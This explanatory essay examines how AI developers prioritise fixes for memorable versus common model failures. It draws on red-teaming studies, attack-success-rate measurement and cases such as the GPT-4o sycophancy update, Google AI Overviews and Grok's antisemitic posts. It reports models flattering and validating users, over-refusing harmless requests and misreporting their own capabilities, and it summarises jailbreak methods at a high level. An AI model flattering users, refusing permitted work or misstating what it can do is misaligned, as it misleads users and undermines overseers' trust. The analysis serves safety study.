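# Do memorable failures decide which AI model behaviours get fixed first?

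## What would it mean for memorable failures to set the priorities?

Large language models are programs that learn to write replies from very large collections of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer them to the public in products like ChatGPT. The models sometimes fail, which here means behaving in a way that their developers or the public regard as harmful or wrong, such as stating a falsehood with confidence, praising a plan that deserved a warning, or writing out instructions for a weapon. A fix is any change meant to stop such a failure.

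A developer usually knows of more failures than its staff can work on at once, so someone has to decide which to fix first. Memorable failures may get priority. A grotesque reply that spreads on social media may get attention within days, while a dull error in everyday use waits. But some rare failures are also the most dangerous, and a company that fixes those first may be doing the right thing. We need some definitions and a little arithmetic to tell whether a company is putting memorable failures first or dangerous ones.

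Counting failures requires a rule for when two incidents are the same failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a practical rule, which is to group two incidents together if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. Advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a mechanism. Without such a rule, a broad enough label can make any failure look common. For example, taking a wrong earthquake location from an outdated web page is a rare failure that an engineer can build a fix for, but it looks common when counted under "false statements".

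### How failures come to light

Much of the search for failures happens before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's methods at the time. Staff ran a fixed set of tests, called an evaluation suite, and experienced employees chatted with the new model to see whether anything felt off. For riskier releases, red-teamers deliberately tried to make the model fail. The company then gave the model to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. A developer can also replay past conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often it will fail, which is called deployment simulation.

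After release, users complain or post screenshots, journalists write stories, and outside researchers file reports through bug bounties, which pay for flaws the company did not know about. Some events end up in public databases of AI incidents, which are reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. An event gets into a database only if someone notices the harm, blames the AI, keeps a record and reports it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that acute, dramatic and novel harms to vocal, English-speaking individuals meet these conditions most easily.

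Usage data reveal a different sort of failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to review old ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judged whether ChatGPT had caused the change. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The examples are mostly mundane. ChatGPT promised to continue a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. It answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. It ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help. This method can miss failures too, because a user who believes a false answer or enjoys undeserved praise may stay cheerful.

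### What a fix costs

The easiest fix is to add a sentence or two to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper about a verbal habit of language models, recommends trying this first because it needs no engineering and a developer can undo it instantly. A prompt change is also fast. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began rolling back to the previous version of the model on the Monday, which took around 24 hours.

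A filter is a separate program that inspects what users type or what the model writes, and blocks some of it. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, companies mostly use controls of this kind because they can update them quickly without retraining the model. Filters leave the model itself unchanged, so it keeps the unwanted ability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for filters aimed mainly at weapons-related requests. The first version added 23.7% to computing costs and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The newer version adds about 1% to computing costs, and the refusal rate on harmless queries fell to 0.05%. At the first version's rate, a billion harmless queries would lead to 3.8 million extra refusals, so a fix for a rare failure can create a common one.

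Further training changes the model itself and is usually the slowest route. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the need for computing power, data collection and long validation, and puts major releases at one or two a year. Some companies move faster. OpenAI shipped five major updates to one ChatGPT model in roughly its first year. As a middle way, Arif and colleagues trained a short string of numbers that a vendor can attach to the front of every input. It steered several small models towards the behaviour of a safer one, and for one model it was only 0.003% of the model's size. The approach needs a safer model to imitate, which a company facing a new failure may not have.

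These differences in effort make priorities harder to judge. A company that fixed a trivial failure on the day it appeared may only have added a line to a system prompt.

### Expected harm

The prevalence of a failure, also called its base rate, is the share of real conversations, messages or users in which it occurs. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred. Severity is how much harm one occurrence does. Together they give the expected harm:

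expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

To see how the formula works, suppose a model has a billion conversations and two failures could occur in any of them, so each failure's rate equals its prevalence. Failure A is shocking and occurs once in 10 million conversations, while failure B is a nuisance and occurs once in 2,000. The severity figures are in made-up units, with one occurrence of B counting as 1.

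| Failure | Rate | Occurrences | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| B | 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| A, with a higher severity | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If A's severity is 1,000, B does five times as much harm as A, and a company guided by the formula would start with B. If A's severity is 10,000, A does twice as much harm as B, and the company would start with A. The two do equal harm when A's severity is 5,000. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how bad A is, and counting conversations would not settle the disagreement. Tail risks, which are very rare failures of very high severity, are even harder to rank because the formula multiplies a tiny number by a huge one, and nobody knows either precisely.

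Severity scores in current use do not solve this. The judges that Sheahan describes rated each failure from 0 to 7, and the more capable judges came closer to human experts' ratings. Such a scale can separate mild failures from serious ones, but because it stops at 7, using its scores directly in the formula would give A at most 700 points of harm against B's 500,000. Someone has to decide how many mild failures equal one catastrophe, and that is partly a moral decision.

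Exposure also affects how bad a failure rate sounds. If B can arise only when a user asks for computer code, and one conversation in 20 involves code, then its exposure is 50 million and its failure rate is 1 in 100. The product is the same 500,000 occurrences, but "fails one time in a hundred" sounds much worse than "one conversation in 2,000". Tests often report the rate within a narrow set of occasions, and a reader who mistakes that rate for the prevalence will badly overestimate how common the failure is.

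Attack success rate can lead to the same mistake. It is the share of adversarial attempts that make a model fail, and many of those attempts are jailbreaks, inputs crafted to get a model to produce what its training taught it to refuse. A rate of 50% is the same whether ten people or ten million are trying. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) relays a complaint that jailbreak research pursues small gains in this rate and neglects the consequences, including whether an attacker could have found the same material with a web search. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that harm follows a failure. A wrong dosage that a pharmacist catches is a failure that does little harm, and an average severity should include such cases.

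### Why a vivid failure can seem common

People rarely have the numbers the formula requires, so they estimate frequency in other ways. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. They thought it was a sensible approach because frequent things are generally easier to remember. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

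In one of their ten studies, people listened to a recording of 39 names of well-known men and women, one name every two seconds. Some heard 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One set of listeners wrote down the names they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. A separate set of 99 listeners said whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the more famous group.

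The error is small, one name in 39, and fewer people might well have made it if the list had been lopsided. Outside the laboratory the errors can be larger. *Availability*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, recounts a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide killed more people than suicide, when suicide killed twice as many. Wanting to be right may not help much. Tversky and Kahneman paid people for accurate answers in a related study about the position of letters in words, and the payments made no difference.

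In the same way, a product manager who has seen a screenshot of one appalling AI reply forty times will remember it better than half a million conversations with a slightly wrong answer, and may come to think such replies are typical. But these experiments tested how people judged frequency when they had nothing to look up. A company has logs of its conversations, and a manager who reads a count does not need to rely on memory. The heuristic should therefore distort managers' judgements most when nobody has counted the failures.

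### How a group can talk itself into a priority

Screenshots also circulate among people who influence one another. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied this kind of influence in public alarms about environmental risks. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which people voice a belief, and others hear it more often, find it more plausible and voice it in turn.

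One of the two motives that drive a cascade is the wish to be right. Suppose Ames appears to think a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but accepts the claim because Ames does. Cotton would have rejected the idea but now sees two believers, and by the time Entin hears about it, all his friends agree. The group now has five believers, but their belief may rest on only one person's evidence.

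The other motive is reputation. People say what they expect others to approve of, even if they privately disagree. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of an official who thinks a spill is harmless but tones down that opinion as "reputational insurance", so that nobody can call her weak on the environment if the public later becomes alarmed. Doubters also have to explain themselves at length, while people who share the alarm don't have to explain anything. Some doubters therefore go quiet, so the next person hears less disagreement and has more reason to stay quiet too.

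Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. Frightening press reports began in the late 1970s, and people who questioned the health data risked fierce criticism. In 1980 a panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings had no appreciable influence on what followed. The authorities relocated hundreds of families, and Congress passed a clean-up law with $1.6 billion of spending over five years. A large federal study in 1982 found no evidence of environmental contamination in the evacuated area. Kuran and Sunstein picked this case because it fits their theory, so it cannot show how often alarms are mistaken. They also accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems.

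Employees at an AI company might call a viral failure urgent because doing so carries no risk to their reputation, whereas saying in a meeting that it is rare and mostly harmless does. This could happen even if everyone there knew the correct prevalence figure. Better measurement would correct mistaken beliefs about frequency, but it would do much less to reduce people's reluctance to act on accurate ones.

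### What would count as skew

A company's priorities are skewed towards memorable failures if it tends to fix more vivid failures first, even after one accounts for their severity, prevalence, likely future spread and the resources needed to fix them. Without these adjustments, almost any company's priorities would appear skewed, because severe failures tend to be vivid. A company that cared only about severity would still fix many vivid failures early.

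The time each fix takes can reverse the ranking. In the invented example where A's severity is 1,000, suppose that fixing A takes one working day and fixing B takes twenty. Fixing A then removes 100,000 units of harm per day of work and fixing B removes 25,000, so A, the shocking failure, should be fixed first even though it does less harm in total.

Future spread matters most for jailbreaks. Once somebody posts a working one, thousands of people can copy it, so its past prevalence is a poor guide to how common it will become. Publicity is therefore a good reason to fix a jailbreak quickly. It is a weaker reason when users cannot reproduce the failure on purpose, because a news story about a model's arithmetic errors does not make those errors more frequent.

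Damage to the company's own reputation is deliberately left out of the four factors. A company that hurries to fix an embarrassing but harmless reply may be acting sensibly in its own interest, but its priorities are still skewed if the aim is to reduce harm to users and the public.

An investigator would need a list of every failure a company knew about, including the ones it never fixed. For each failure, the list would need the date and channel of discovery, the prevalence before any publicity, an estimate of the work involved in a fix, a forecast of spread, a measure of public attention and the date of any fix. The people scoring severity should not know which failures had been in the news, since coverage could influence their scores. They should also differ in outlook, because a panel of like-minded engineers could mistake its own values for the correct severity. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues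 (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied to Sunstein that public disputes about risk partly express competing cultural values. The investigator could then compare failures that match on severity, prevalence, work involved and expected spread to see whether the more famous ones were fixed sooner.

No AI company publishes a complete record of what it fixes and why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the nearest thing to a survey of their stated rules, scores twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. None of the twelve published probability or severity scores for ranking the risks it had identified, and none committed to using red-team findings in its risk models. Those policies deal with catastrophic risks, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more internally than it writes down. GitLab, a software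 company, does publish a rule for ordinary software. The *Bug Prioritization* page of its public handbook describes an automated monthly list of each team's top ten open bugs, ranked partly by severity and security, which product managers use to plan the next round of work.

Public incident databases cannot show how often AI systems fail, because they mostly capture highly visible events and don't record how many times nothing went wrong. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends getting those figures from the private audit data of the organisations that run the systems.

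## What determines which failures red-teamers find and report?

Red-teamers look for failures in areas chosen in advance, so their findings are a deliberate sample. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI's internal teams usually set the first priorities, based on where a new model may have gained abilities, where earlier models broke the company's content rules, and how people are likely to use the product. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

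Outside experts can then add to the list or narrow it. But if nobody lists an area and no tester happens to try it, a failure there will be missing from the results, no matter how many users run into it.

### How much the instructions matter

Psychologists use the term framing effect for a change in people's answers that comes from the way a problem is presented. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, looked for something similar in red-teaming. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions:

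- what the instructions contained: how narrowly they named a risk, their length, any worked examples, any definitions of harm, and rules of conduct
- who took part and how: the testers' expertise, their roles, their incentives, and whether they worked at the same time
- how the exercise ran: the system under attack, the limits on time or queries, the reporting format, and the method of evaluation

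Red-teaming exercises varied widely in scope and length. One simply told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Some gave testers thirty minutes and others two weeks.

Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version mentioned only "physical harm", the next mentioned loss of life, and the most detailed also emphasised instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each of the resulting 45 sets, and an automated procedure refined them. Testing these on five target models made 22,500 attacks,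 of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored the replies out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

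Worked examples made the largest difference, increasing the number of successes by about half. The effect of detail varied by the kind of harm, which the averages hide. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more detailed. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the vaguest instructions and about 5% with either of the more detailed versions. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered refusals that a broad request avoided. A team that asked only about ricin could therefore judge this model to be safer than a team that asked about physical harm in general would.

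A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change in the target model (1.31). Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". A team may find few failures in an area partly because of its instructions, and it cannot rule out harms it never looked for.

The attackers in this study were models, although the original instructions were written for people. A human tester might get bored, ignore half the page or try something from personal experience. The patterns held when a stronger model did the attacking. The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for detail, because these features came with the five original texts and other differences between the texts could explain the results. The instructions do affect what a red team finds, but all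 the factors in the statistical model together, including the target, explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

### Why many attempts make a rare failure look common

Red-teamers can try again and again, which most users don't. Suppose a prompt has a probability *p* of producing a failure each time someone sends it, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *K* attempts produce no failure at all is (1 − *p*)^*K*, so:

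chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing a failure each time it is sent, 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. A thousand attempts give 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, and 5,000 give 99.3%. A persistent red team will therefore probably see the failure and can truthfully report that the model does it, even though a user who sends the same prompt once has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing it.

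Most users never send the prompt. If one conversation in 100,000 contains it once, the failure occurs in 1 in 100 million conversations, or 0.000001%, while the red team's figure for the same failure in the same model is 63%.

Published attack success rates often mix up how well an attack works with how many tries it gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack sampled 392 replies to each harmful request and counted a success if the most promising reply worked. The older attack got one reply per request. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

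Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model. They allowed fifty tries at each request and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each. The two studies used different judges and possibly different settings, which may explain some of the gap, but repeated tries alone can make a model look much less safe.

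### What counts as a success

A success rate also depends on which requests the testers choose. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten political requests, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such a list may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions appropriately.

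A person or program then has to decide whether each reply is harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight automated evaluators from this literature on identical replies from two Llama models. For one type of attack, the measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that was not significant. One evaluator rated the older model as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while another rated the newer one as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%).

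Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Others are plain mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 replies from the newer model that the human labeller had not counted, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The human labels came from one person, so they are a point of comparison rather than ground truth.

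Errors of this kind can distort a comparison between two models even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models fail on half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge tends to raise false alarms on one model and miss failures on the other. A company that used these rates to decide which model needed attention would be acting on a difference created by the judge's errors.

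### Attackers and ordinary users

Attack success rates also leave out users who are not attacking the system. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. They distinguish adversarial users, who try to extract harmful content, from benign users, who encounter it by accident. They consider it "probably worse" when a benign user receives the same content, but note that most AI safety research assumes an adversary.

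Their judgement seems right for upsetting or abusive content. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into encouraging self-harm expects the reply, while a person in distress does not and may act on it. It seems wrong for weapons instructions, because someone who deliberately extracts them is more likely to use them than someone who stumbles on them. So a focus on adversaries is easier to defend for weapons than for upsetting or abusive content.

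Microsoft's team does test for accidental failures. In one operation, the team posed as distressed users, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. In another, it asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender. It generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. This gives a failure rate for each prompt, but a company would still need to know how often users ask for such pictures.

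Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that after finding a prompt that elicits a harmful reply, they may not know how likely it is to do so again, or which similar prompts would also work. The red team identifies risks and separate product teams develop the fixes, so the people who set priorities can receive a disturbing example with no estimate of how often the failure occurs. This leaves them open to the availability heuristic.

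Researchers' attention can also be skewed toward some kinds of attack. Many academic papers use computation to search for text strings that break a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work just as well, and that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums. One model they tested usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when they overlaid the same instructions on an image. A developer who followed the academic literature too closely could defend against sophisticated attacks before more common ones.

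A US government pilot gave the same applications to red-teamers and to ordinary testers. Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), told red-teamers to "break" the applications' guardrails, for example by getting a television guide to reveal plot twists. It asked ordinary testers to use the same guide to learn about a series without spoilers. Annotators then assessed whether the conversations violated the guardrails. NIST gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

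| Application | Red-teamers | Ordinary testers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 |

Red-teaming gave the higher score each time, as one would expect. But on a broader score that included the testers' own opinions, the television guide did worse with ordinary testers (4.29) than with red-teamers (3.55). The ordinary testers gave it middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, which the red-teamers' questionnaire did not cover. They did not complain of spoilers. Three examples from a pilot cannot establish a general pattern, but here the ordinary testers identified a dull problem that the red-team exercise was not designed to find.

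### Prizes, papers and reputations

Cash incentives, such as contest prizes and bug bounties, also influence what red-teamers look for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and rivals could take the prize by finding a shorter one. The top scorer won $8,000. These prizes gave competitors no reason to consider whether ordinary users would ever encounter the failures they found.

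Other contests award points. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes a public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where participants looked for 21 kinds of vulnerability in models from eight developers. The organisers scored it like a capture-the-flag game, in which hackers collect points for solving challenges.

Researchers compete for publications, and Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that one new failure is often enough for a paper about an attack, whereas a defence has to survive many attacks on many models. An attack can also keep its prestige after it stops working, because other researchers think it revealed something basic about the system. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The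 ratio was 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals, but only 1.12 to 1 at AI venues.

These counts are weak evidence about incentives. Some of the reviews were about a type of attack, so they cited more attack papers, and companies may keep their defences secret. Attack papers are not necessarily about striking failures either. Zhang's argument that novelty is rewarded is more relevant than the ratio. If a researcher gets more credit for finding a new failure than for better estimating how common an old one is, the literature will contain many more examples than estimates.

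Red-teaming does not always favour exotic failures, because a hurried team may report the same easy one repeatedly. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six exercises, mostly by AI companies, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 paper with the same lead author as the framing study. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone untested. Experts with more time explored different risks in more depth.

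### Is red-teaming "security theatre"?

Feffer and colleagues (2024) argue that treating red-teaming as an answer to every concern about AI safety comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. The six exercises they reviewed had no common standard for what to test or disclose. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and only half resulted in public examples of what had gone wrong. Companies often left out the details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether they had dealt with the problems, or whether they fixed red-team findings ahead of more common failures.

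The criticism is strongest when a company uses red-teaming as a general measure of safety, because a list of failures that a team set out to find is a poor estimate of how often the model fails. Some practitioners come close to using it this way. One industry employee told Singh and colleagues that red-teaming makes up for the lack of good evaluations of generative models and is "our evaluation to some extent".

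Defenders can reply that red-teaming was never meant to provide such an estimate. Ahmad and colleagues put discovering new risks first among its goals. OpenAI's red-teamers, for example, found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice, though it wasn't meant to. A company can't count how often a failure happens until someone has thought of it. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from their criticism when it serves as an "existence proof", meaning a demonstration that a failure can happen. The 2024 paper on security theatre also concedes that all six exercises revealed harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

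A representative sample is a bad tool for finding very rare failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10 million, then by the formula above, a reviewer who reads a million randomly chosen conversations has a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. The reviewer would need to read about 30 million for a 95% chance. A red-teamer who suspects the failure might produce it in an afternoon. If the failure is severe enough, finding it is worth the effort, even though the red-teamer's sample is unrepresentative.

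*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests using red-teaming to identify failures and field testing, in which people use a system in realistic conditions, to find out to what extent those failures occur in regular use. A red team's list should therefore not be treated as a ranking. NIST likewise designed its field tests to help reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction did good or harm. Red-teamers could make field testing easier by reporting their instructions and the number of attempts behind each success. Eleven successes in 11,000 attempts with the same prompt would suggest a failure rate of about 0.1%, whereas a single screenshot gives no rate. The developer would still have to find out how often real users send similar prompts.

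## What do companies do when a failure goes viral?

Once a model is public, anyone can post a screenshot of it misbehaving, and the company may learn of the failure at the same time as everyone else. In several well-documented cases, the company acted within days. To compare these cases, we need to know for each one what people saw, how quickly the company acted, what it changed, whether it said how often the failure occurred, and whether it added a test to catch it next time.

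### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The problem came from the last stage of training, in which a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the model learns to write more of the kinds that score well. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often approve of replies that agree with them, so the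 new signal probably made the model more agreeable.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Results generally looked good on its evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk "for a while" and researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

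The only warning came from employees who chatted with the model before launch. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. The update had good test results, and OpenAI released it despite these concerns. It later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". It told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a messenger from God. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and it made the prompt edit and rollback described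 earlier.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a launch even when metrics look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It did not say how many conversations had been affected. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

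In this case the testers' impressions were right and the aggregate numbers were misleading. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the problem was what it measured. Users who enjoy flattery will give a flattering model good ratings, so the failure may have improved the score. A direct measure of sycophancy might have caught it. The case is therefore a good argument against relying on user approval, but a weak one against measurement in general. We also don't know how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. If they do with most updates, a company that stopped every time would hold back many good ones.

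The update changed the model's general manner, and the "messenger from God" case was an extreme example of a tendency that may have been common. OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a company that ranked failures by expected harm might have acted just as fast.

### Google's search answers and historical images

Google launched AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above its search results, to US users in May 2024. Within days, PPC Land recounts, people were sharing one overview that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza and another that recommended eating rocks. Google replied on 30 May with *AI Overviews*, which explains that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Almost the only web page on the subject was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and the overview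 repeated it. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved the detection of nonsensical questions, limited the use of satire and forum posts, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they were not helping. It said that it does not fix queries one by one. A ridiculous failure can be worth an engineer's time if it points to a broad weakness. Blocking the rock question alone would have helped almost no ordinary users, but keeping jokes out of the summaries could improve the answers to many questions that people do ask.

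Google also gave a frequency, which companies seldom do in these situations. It found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which an overview appeared. The figure covers only content that is harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, so it is not an error rate. An overview that gives the wrong date for a battle would not normally count, and Google did not say whether the ones about glue and rocks did. Google said overviews were as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes web pages, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

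The word "unique" presumably means that Google counted each different query once, so if a million people had asked the same question and received the same dangerous answer, that would count as one violation. The figure therefore doesn't measure what share of searches went wrong, and it covers only the violations that Google found.

Before the launch, Google had tested with red-teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on some live searches. A sample of typical queries would be very unlikely to include the rock question. Google did not announce a new permanent test.

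Three months earlier, Google had responded to a different embarrassment by switching a feature off. Its Gemini chatbot began making pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Users were soon angry about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people, Gizmodo Australia (2024) reported. Google disabled the tool on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

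In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request like "football players", but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Pausing the generation of images of people stopped the offensive pictures at once, but it also stopped harmless pictures of footballers and dog walkers. Raghavan did not say how often the offensive pictures appeared, so outsiders could not judge whether such a broad fix was proportionate. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned.

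### Grok's repeated failures

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers posts publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt that affected what it said about Musk, Donald Trump and misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, told users the company had reverted the instruction "immediately" once people pointed it out. In May, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and made the prompt public.

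The failure in July was worse. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a code update late on 7 July, which it said had accidentally brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

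Some of the repairs were very specific. Willison (2025), a programmer who followed the edits to the published prompts, describes one for what he calls the "Hitler surname problem". It told Grok not to trust the web or X about its own identity, and xAI later tightened the wording. An edit like this may work well for one question. But the May and July failures both followed changes to Grok's instructions, and a compulsory set of test questions after every such change might have caught both. If incidents count as the same failure when one mechanism would prevent them, these two may be one failure, and xAI may have fixed its symptoms twice without fixing the failure itself. In its July explanation, xAI did not say how often the failure had occurred or mention a new test.

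Around the new year of 2026, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise stripped down. According to Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt, Musk initially joined in, asking for a picture of himself in a bikini and calling the result "perfect". As more of the press pointed out that some of the images showed children, he said people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences", and arrests and lawsuits followed.

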